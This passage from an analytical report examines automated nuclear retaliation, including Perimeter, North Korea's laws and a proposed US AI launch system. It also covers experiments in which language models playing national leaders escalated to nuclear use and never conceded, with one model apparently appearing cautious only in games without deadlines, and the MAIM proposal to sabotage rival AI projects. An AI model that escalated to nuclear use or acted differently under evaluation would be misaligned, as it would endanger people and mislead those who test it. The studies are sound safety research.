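Perimeter does nothing to protect the missiles. In an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, Viktor Yesin, the former missile officer, said that the system still worked and that Russia had improved it, but that it could launch only the missiles that survived the first attack. In the earlier example, a first strike leaves about 19 of 100 launchers, and Perimeter could get an order only to those 19. Automating retaliation is therefore a poor answer to AI that finds launchers, but a better one to AI that helps a rival kill leaders or cut their communications.

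The United States built similar rockets to broadcast launch orders but, according to Boulanin and colleagues, never built an equivalent of Perimeter because it feared that a malfunction could cause a nuclear catastrophe.

### North Korea's law

North Korea published a law in September 2022 that requires automatic nuclear retaliation. If an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) interprets this as a signal that killing Kim Jong Un would not stop North Korea from using its nuclear weapons. South Korea had openly planned strikes on the North's leaders and practised them with the United States.

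The condition is much looser than Perimeter's. It requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death, so a conventional missile that landed near a command bunker might meet it.

Analysts disagree about whether the law means that a machine would launch the strike. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that people would carry it out, probably by following an order Kim had prepared for specific weapons and targets. The law also creates a command organisation to assist Kim from decision to execution. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher writing for APLN, thinks North Korea will probably try to build something like Perimeter in the long term, but that reading the clause as pre-delegation goes too far. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reported that experts thought the clause showed Kim's fear of a decapitation strike,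 which is consistent with either reading.

38 North's reading seems more likely for now, because a machine that retaliates needs sensors that can recognise an attack, and Lee acknowledges that North Korea's early warning is weak. An officer acting on a sealed order needs much less equipment.

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that South Korea released a version of the text in May and that North Korea published it in full in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces among the four main changes.

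The amendment's Article 89 only lets Kim hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to other people. In the translation in Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), he commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. Some news reports presented the amendment as providing for an automatic strike, including The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) and Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. The word "automatically" comes from the 2022 law, which may still apply alongside the new article.

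It isn't clear how much the amendment changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority, and links it to the spread of the country's nuclear force across more kinds of launcher. Crews hiding in remote areas might lose contact with the capital, so they need some way to get an order if Kim is dead. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the amendment probably just publicises wartime plans that have existed for years, and that the 2022 law already provided for delegated authority. But 38 North's own 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor.

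Kim may never use the power to delegate. He has replaced senior military leaders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he doesn't trust them much. Even so, North Korea, which SIPRI thought the state most likely to be tempted by full automation, has now written a human alternative into its constitution.

### Leaving the decision to other people

A state can prepare for its leader's death without a machine. 38 North's 2022 analysis compared five arrangements that Kim could choose.

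| Arrangement | What happens if the leader is killed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-set order | Officers carry out a plan the leader approved earlier | Little chance to adapt the plan to events |
| Line of succession | A named successor decides | The successor may prefer to survive rather than retaliate, or may become a rival while the leader is alive |
| Delegation after a decision | Officers settle the details of a strike the leader has already ordered | The leader may die before giving the order |
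| Pre-delegation | Officers decide for themselves under stated conditions | Officers may know too little to judge correctly |
| Hybrid | Front-line units can fire short-range weapons, and the leader keeps control of the rest | The leader's death could still silence the long-range missiles |

38 North calls the pre-set order an "automatic" model, although people would carry it out. "Automatic" can therefore describe either an officer following orders or a computer, which helps explain the confusion over North Korea's law.

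Other states have used or considered pre-delegation. According to *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, an American president's power to order nuclear use can pass to subordinate officers. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister.

Human delegates can notice things nobody planned for. They might learn that an explosion was an accident at a weapons depot, that their radio has failed, or that a ceasefire began an hour ago. But they might misread events from an isolated post, or fire because they were frightened or angry.

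Pre-delegation works best for weapons that can survive for a long time. A British submarine commander who loses contact with London can spend days trying to find out what happened. An officer in charge of a silo that may be destroyed in ten minutes does not have that time, so the leader of a state that relies on silos may see little difference between delegating a launch to that officer and delegating it to a machine.

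### Why a state might prefer a machine

A machine could retaliate faster than people, which would appeal to a state that feared a decapitation strike or a very fast conventional defeat. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state already losing a conventional war might automate launch as a gamble, to make its nuclear threats more believable.

That last motive depends on an argument about commitment. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear-armed state is hard to make credible because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine has no interest in survival. If a government switches on a system that will fire when the enemy crosses a certain line, and can't easily switch it off, the enemy can no longer count on the government changing its mind.

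Invented numbers show how little belief this might require. Suppose a state would lose 50 by giving in to a threat and 1,000 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a nuclear attack is above 5 per cent. It thinks a human leader would carry out the threat with a probability of only 2 per cent, so it resists. Then the leader announces that a machine is in control. If such a machine would fire 90 per cent of the time, and q is the probability that it really exists, the chance of an attack is:

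0.90q + 0.02(1 − q)

This exceeds 5 per cent once q is above about 3.4 per cent, so the threatened state should give in even if it thinks there is only about a one-in-29 chance that the machine is real.

Real governments may be more stubborn than this, partly because giving in once could invite more threats. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey of British politicians and voters and found a modest effect. The calculation also weakens the case for building the machine, because a bluff could produce most of the benefit without the risk of a malfunction.

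The same argument applies to retaliation. Once an attack has destroyed a country, killing millions of people in the attacking country does nothing for the survivors. A dead leader's successor might see that and hold back. An attacker that expects this may think it can launch a decapitation strike without facing retaliation, but it can't expect a machine to hold back.

Automation could also appeal to autocrats who distrust their officers, as Horowitz has argued. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated launch would be more believable from an autocracy known to distrust its military. But the ruler would then have to trust the engineers who wrote the software and the technicians who maintained it. A disloyal programmer could disable all of the missiles, not just the group that one crew controls.

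### The proposal for an American system

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s took hours to reach the United States, and submarine-launched missiles later cut this to about 15 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might avoid detection until very late.

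They considered three options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could watch for attack preparations and strike first. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, in the hope that equal danger would lead them to negotiate. Each had serious drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth option, a command system based on AI.

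Their 2024 article explains how the system might work. In peacetime, a new president would go through a wide range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a reply to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the reply that best fitted those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and itself authorise the reply. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary.

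Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they didn't. Lowther and McGiffin say they oppose using general AI for this. They also point out that the United States has accepted something similar before. Some early B-52 bombers carried a device meant to detonate their nuclear weapons if the crew were incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

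The proposal found little support. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted its eerie similarities to the Soviet system. Boulanin and colleagues treated it as a notable exception to experts' general agreement that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command.

The American system would go further than Perimeter, which, in SIPRI's account, waits for a nuclear explosion and then leaves the choice to people. It would act on signs of incoming weapons and choose the reply, so its automatic mode would be a form of launch on warning without a leader's decision.

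Requiring the algorithms to agree is a sensible safeguard, but it limits how much time the system could save. The algorithms would probably agree about a large missile attack, which produces clear signals. They are most likely to disagree about stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which produce ambiguous data and were the reason for the proposal. If they disagreed, the decision would go back to a president with even less time left.

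Matching an attack to the closest scenario also assumes that the scenarios cover what happens. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way a program can learn the board game Go. A president might approve a large reply to a surprise attack from Russia, and the software might later choose that reply when a rogue commander has fired only a few missiles.

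Their objection to relying on survivable forces is also weaker than it looks. They count the deaths of many Americans in the first strike as a drawback of that approach. But an automated reply, like launch on warning, could save those people mainly by deterring the attack, and submarines that can retaliate days later already help deter it.

The most useful part of the proposal is having presidents rehearse their choices in peacetime. This needs no automatic mode, because a president could still make the final decision personally. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so they might face the decision for the first time in a real attack.

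### Why leaders might refuse

The risk that a machine will launch by mistake depends heavily on what triggers it. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes how an alert reached the three briefcases used for nuclear decisions, one of which was with President Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin and his advisers tracked the rocket during an emergency conference, and Russian forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. A machine programmed to fire on warning might have launched, while one programmed to wait for a nuclear explosion would not have.

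A system that waits for signs of an explosion could still launch by mistake in wartime. A conventional attack on a capital could cut the link to the war room and shake the ground, and if it hit a nuclear power station or a warhead store, it could also release radioactivity. The same attack could then produce several of the signals that the designers had treated as separate evidence.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, as an example of the harm modern software can do when it fails. Engineers could correct the aircraft afterwards, but a nuclear-armed state might not survive the first accident with an automated launch system.

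Hackers could feed such a machine false signs of an attack to make it fire, perhaps to start a war between two of their enemies. A rival planning a first strike could instead try to hack it to keep it from firing. If the system does nothing while its link to the war room works, the rival could kill the leaders and then fake the link's signal. A simple rule-based system is easier for its owner to check, but also easier for an attacker to exploit if its logic leaks. With machine learning, the logic might be hard for both to understand.

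Leaders would also lose the option to stop the machine. If a government went to war with the machine switched on and then lost contact with it, the machine might still launch after the government had agreed to a ceasefire. An enemy that had crossed a line by mistake could not explain itself to the machine or bargain with it, as it could with a general. An off switch would help, but the easier the machine was to stop, the less it would add to an ordinary threat, because the enemy would know that the government could back down.

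Political leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, and a decision to launch nuclear weapons could destroy their country. According to the detailed accounts, the Soviet system addressed this concern by staying off until the leaders switched it on.

Finally, a machine can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter classified until the end of the Cold War. Suppose a state in a severe crisis faces a 2 per cent chance of a decapitation strike over a month. Suppose also that a launch machine would deter half of those attacks if the rival knew about it, but would have a 0.3 per cent chance of firing by mistake that month. Announcing the machine would cut the risk of war from about 2 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Keeping it secret would raise the risk to about 2.3 per cent, unless the machine also stopped the state's leaders from firing on a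 false alarm.

In a quiet month with a one-in-10,000 chance of attack, even a known machine would increase the danger unless its chance of firing by mistake was below one in 20,000. This is a strong reason not to leave such a system switched on.

Rivals might not believe a state that announced it had let a machine launch its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state would publish the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness, and that any state has a reason to bluff if automated threats work. A public announcement would put a leader's reputation at stake, and a rival's spies might confirm or disprove the claim. The rival's most dangerous mistake would be to dismiss a true claim as a bluff and then trigger the launch.

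### Does SIPRI's judgement still hold?

Boulanin and colleagues doubted in 2020 that any major nuclear-armed state would seriously consider full automation, because of the consequences of failure and general agreement that giving up human control would be morally wrong.

Most public evidence since then supports them. The United States and China have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions. The head of US Strategic Command and the Indian government have both promised to leave the final decision to people, and Putin's remarks about Petrov suggest he understands the danger of leaving it to an algorithm.

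Russia's formal arrangements also leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to its leaders. The Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* explains that Russian law makes the president the highest authority on nuclear matters, and Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes a command centre that manages nuclear use when the top political and military leaders decide on it. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that in November 2020 Putin urged officials to keep improving the nuclear command system, however modern it already was. A better command system can reduce the need for automated launch if it keeps leaders in contact with their forces.

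This evidence is limited because a Soviet official could have made similar statements in 1986, when Perimeter was already in service but secret. Public promises show what governments want others to believe, and no binding agreement prevents those governments from automating launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz also think that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but they take the possibility more seriously than SIPRI did. They name Russia as a state that might use an automated threat to keep NATO out of a war. They argue that a leader who expected to lose power, or worse, after a conventional defeat might accept a risk that would be foolish for the country. Their argument doesn't depend on the leader having a moral failing or making a mistake.

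Better AI has probably done more to make automated launch tempting than to make it technically possible. Boulanin and colleagues noted that fairly traditional rule-based software would be enough to automate command further, and the Soviet Union came close with 1980s computers. States have held back mainly because they didn't want automated launch. As AI gets better at judging ambiguous data, some leaders may come to trust it with more. They may also feel forced to rely on it if it makes their rivals better at finding bunkers and breaking into networks.

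SIPRI's judgement therefore still looks right for a machine that could launch at any time without a person, but it is less reassuring about systems that stop just short of that. An AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a reply, leaving an officer in a bunker two minutes to confirm the recommendation. The state could truthfully say that a person made the decision, even if that person had no independent way to check the machine's assessment.

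## What do experiments show about automated threats and AI advice in a nuclear crisis?

An officer with two minutes to confirm a machine's assessment may check it or accept it unchecked. Researchers can't observe this choice in a real nuclear crisis, so they use surveys, war games and simulations. Some test how people respond to automated threats and AI advice, and others put language models in the role of a leader or adviser.

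### Would an automated threat make a rival back down?

A state gains from automating its nuclear threats only if its rival takes them more seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs).

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. All participants first read a vague form of this warning, which did not mention nuclear weapons, and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

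The researchers surveyed 800 citizens in September 2023. Of those who read the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, compared with 56 per cent of those who read an explicit threat of either kind. People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the version in which Putin decides. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent).

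The automated version of the threat had said that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. A February 2024 survey of about 1,060 citizens left out that sentence because a real system might have an override. Citizens still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automating the threat raised public belief in it by over 13 points.

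In October 2024, 117 MPs read all three versions.

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

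Automation made almost no difference to whether MPs believed the threat, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line, which is ten or eleven of the 117. The MPs behaved as the theory predicted, but apparently not for the reason it gave, which was that automation makes a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

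The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. Automation accounts for about a third of the shift between the vague warning and the automated threat on the seven-point scale (0.18 of 0.56 points), but about two thirds of the shift in the share of MPs who would support crossing the line (9 of 13.3 percentage points). In a group this small, a few people moving across the middle of the scale could produce the difference between the two measures.

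Making a threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. Explicit threats made citizens more afraid of Russia, more supportive of significantly higher defence spending, and less supportive of giving up British nuclear weapons. A state that made such a threat out of insecurity might therefore end up facing a better-armed rival.

Two features of the scenario limit how far the results apply to insecure states. First, it stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on, so it left out the doubt a real rival would have about whether the system existed. Second, Russia was using the threat to protect a conquest. A state that feared decapitation would more likely automate retaliation for a nuclear attack, a threat the surveys did not test.

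### War games with a hackable command network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many players who could exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command system during a crisis did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

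These figures describe the side with the advantage, so they are better evidence of what an insecure state has to fear than of how it would react. They suggest that the fear is reasonable. A government that suspects a flaw in its command network can't assume that a rival who found the flaw would refrain from exploiting it.

The launch figure alone doesn't show that the exploit caused the attacks, since groups without one might also have launched. Players may also trust an exploit in a game more than a government would trust its hackers. Still, the players had relevant experience and made decisions in groups, as governments do.

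### How often do people follow wrong AI advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They learned to recognise three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five aircraft. They then had seven or ten seconds to look at each of ten more. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

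Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those with the most background. A short introductory course could therefore make officers less careful than no course. The evidence about experts is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works.

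Kahn and colleagues compared 236 of the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and the cadets did better. On the easier aircraft, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates for only the trials in which it was wrong are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, adjusted for differences such as age and AI background.

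Military training may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, which is about what guessing would achieve. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

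Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible if the description is true. But a state that rushes a warning system into service may tell its officers that the system is thoroughly tested, and officers trained to trust tested systems would then be more likely to follow its mistakes.

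Missile warning could produce more automation bias than this experiment did. The experiment's recommendations were wrong about as often as they were right, while a good warning system is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also tested only whether people accept wrong recommendations. It did not measure how often people fail to act because a system gives no warning, as an officer might if the software missed a real attack.

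### Language models as national leaders

Governments already use language models to analyse intelligence and plan operations, so a model's advice could reach leaders in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three models behave when they play the leaders themselves.

Two models controlled fictional nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme by accident.

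Payne ran 21 games, with each model playing a side 14 times. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened all-out nuclear war or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
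| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Two of the three cases came from a scenario about fear of a first strike, the scenario closest to an insecure state's position.

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

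Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, especially for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. GPT-5.2 could therefore have passed as a cautious adviser in a safety test with no deadline. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, including the one about a first strike and one about regime survival, so the games can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes.

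The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear fighting weakened both sides' forces, but winning depended on territory, so a model that refused to escalate would usually lose. The prompts added to the pressure by describing one leader as a risk-taker given to dramatic gestures. The high rates of nuclear use show that the models would use nuclear weapons to win a game, which is worrying in an adviser, but they don't measure how often a model would recommend using them to a government.

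### Language models as nuclear advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models directly for advice. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. For each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether they told it that the country's survival was at stake. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

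Because these questions have no agreed right answer, the main score is the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or attack. It ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu AI's GLM, both made by Chinese companies. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended a nuclear attack in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

In one scenario, a rival has destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, which is almost exactly the position of an insecure state. In the example that Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended that the United States respond to such an attack by China with a nuclear threat. Its reasoning was that the losses endangered the American second-strike capability, and that doing nothing or responding conventionally might not convey how serious this was.

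The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model supplied an argument for it. If a model recommends the threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once.

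The country being advised affected the advice more than the added sentences did. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea, 20 per cent of that to Pakistan and 10 per cent of that to the United States. This may partly reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. But an American analyst who used a model to simulate North Korea might see about three times as many nuclear moves as when it simulated the United States, and could take the difference as evidence about North Korea.

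The nuclear share rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 when the scenario added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The addition made no significant difference for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

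GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, but recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to the benchmark. The fact that a game gives a model many chances to escalate explains little of this gap. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each turn carried the same independent risk, GPT-5.2 would have needed about a 6 per cent chance of nuclear use per turn to reach 64 per cent. At the benchmark's rate, the chance over a whole game would have been less than 0.2 per cent. The opponent's moves, the deadlines and the rules for winning probably explain most of the difference, so a figure for how likely a model is to use nuclear weapons means little without a description of the test.

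The benchmark covers somewhat newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's games did, but it has no deadlines, so it can't show whether those versions would react to deadlines as GPT-5.2 seemed to. Developers have since released stronger models than any in either study, and the older results don't show whether these would behave better or worse.

### How far do the results carry over to real leaders?

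MPs are closer to real decision-makers than most survey participants, though few of them will ever advise on nuclear use. Politicians usually respond to experiments much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, in which the effects on elites and on the public pointed in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time. But other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and so did the British surveys, in which automation made the threat more believable to citizens but not to MPs. Results from the public are therefore weak evidence of how a president or general would respond.

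There is even less reason to treat a language model as a stand-in for a leader. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. But fear of losing their missiles could make leaders less restrained.

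The people in these studies also knew that a bad choice would have no real consequences. The British MPs and West Point cadets came from countries with secure nuclear forces, while the leaders of North Korea and Pakistan, whose choices matter most here, are unlikely to take part in such studies. A short questionnaire cannot reproduce years of worry about a rival's technology.

Experiments are better suited to the narrower question of how warning officers use software, because a government can test the people who would do the job. It could insert false alarms into exercises with its own officers and warning system and count how many the officers accept. The result would show how often a false warning is likely to reach the president, but not what the president would do with it.

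## Could an insecure state hide its forces, sabotage the rival's AI or attack first?

The people and models in those experiments could mostly threaten, attack or back down. A government that fears a rival's AI has other options, including three that are not on SIPRI's list. It could hide its nuclear forces better, disable the rival's AI project, or go to war before that project succeeds.

### Hiding from an algorithm

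AI threatens mobile launchers mainly by helping a rival find them, so the obvious response is to make them harder to find. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, if the state adds no weapons but cuts the rival's chance of finding each launcher from 90 to 50 per cent, about 38 warheads get through instead of 13.

A state can hide launchers in several ways:

- **Movement** makes the rival's information out of date. A photograph taken three hours ago is little use against a truck that moves every two hours.
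- **Tunnels** keep launchers out of sight of satellites. But an attacker can block the entrances, as Israel did in Iran, so each tunnel needs several exits.
- **Jamming** drowns the faint echoes that a radar satellite relies on. It also shows the rival roughly where to look, unless the state jams empty areas too.
- **Decoys** give the attacker more targets than it has weapons for.
- **False data** exploit the way an algorithm learns. A state could parade its launchers with covers and fittings that it would remove in wartime, so that a rival's software learns to recognise the wrong features.

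Decoys have worked before. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a survey for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

AI could make decoys less useful. Suppose the state adds 200 decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker locates nine objects in ten. The attacker has 500 warheads to spare and needs three for each target, so it can attack 166 of the 270 objects it has found. If it can't tell decoys from launchers, about 35 of the state's warheads get through, compared with 13 if the state had no decoys. But suppose the attacker's software correctly identifies nine launchers in ten and misclassifies three decoys in ten as launchers. The attacker can then target about 83 of the 90 launchers it has found, and about 18 warheads get through.

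An insecure state could also use AI to hide its forces. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study on AI and nuclear war, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception as much as detection, and could make war more uncertain rather than less. A state could use AI to make hundreds of decoys move and transmit like real units, or to test thousands of camouflage patterns against recognition software. The attacker has the harder job because it has to be right about almost every launcher, while the state only has to create enough doubt to deter an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also mention a possible AI "fog of war machine".

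The main objection is that a state can't be sure its deception works. To test its decoys properly, it would need the rival's satellites and software. A rival that had learned to spot the decoys would keep quiet about it and might even pretend to be fooled. So even if deception made the rival doubtful enough not to attack, the state might still lack confidence in it and be frightened enough to raise its alert level.

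This uncertainty could grow. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) models a related contest between states that build nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for them. The model starts with detection ahead by 50 points to 20. It assumes that evasion technology improves steadily, because companies develop much of it for other purposes, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The range of plausible outcomes widens over time, which is a problem for both sides because neither can tell who is ahead. The pattern may not fully apply to mobile launchers, because armed forces spend heavily on finding those without waiting for a crisis.

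Hiding can also backfire. A rival that can't tell 200 decoys from 100 launchers may plan for 300 launchers and build up its own arsenal to match. Jamming an imaging satellite in a crisis is risky, and jamming a missile-warning satellite is much worse, because it looks like the start of an attack. Complete secrecy is also dangerous, because a rival that doesn't know about hidden launchers may believe it can destroy the state's whole force. The safest approach is probably to let the rival know that decoys and tunnels exist but not where the missiles are. This should lower the risk of nuclear war, because it protects the state's ability to retaliate without strengthening its ability to strike first.

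### Sabotaging the rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable its project before it produces dangerous AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without the other destroying it in return.

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, which might give one state a lead that nobody else could close. A rival that detected this recursion would begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. If every state expects this response, none should try for dominance.

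MAIM is attractive to an insecure nuclear-armed state because it doesn't depend on surviving an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that it works by pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. The state acts before the rival's AI can threaten its missiles. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete.

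Critics doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

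That reply works better for the power grid than for AI, because everyone can see a blackout. An outsider may not be able to tell whether AI is only helping a company's researchers or has replaced them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections but can't know when to carry out the threat without them.

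Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could spread its computing across many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult, since the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Even a successful attack may only delay the project, because developers can go back to the last saved copy of a model. MIRI adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both but never stopped either.

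This weakens the threat. Suppose a state values AI dominance at V and expects rivals to disable its project with a probability of 80 per cent. It would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily, so if sabotage does no further harm, trying is still worth 0.2V. To deter the state from trying, rivals would have to inflict additional harm equivalent to at least V/4 whenever they disabled the project. If V is the value of dominating the world, a quarter of that is an enormous punishment. States that relied on MAIM might therefore have to threaten much more than data centres, as MIRI fears.

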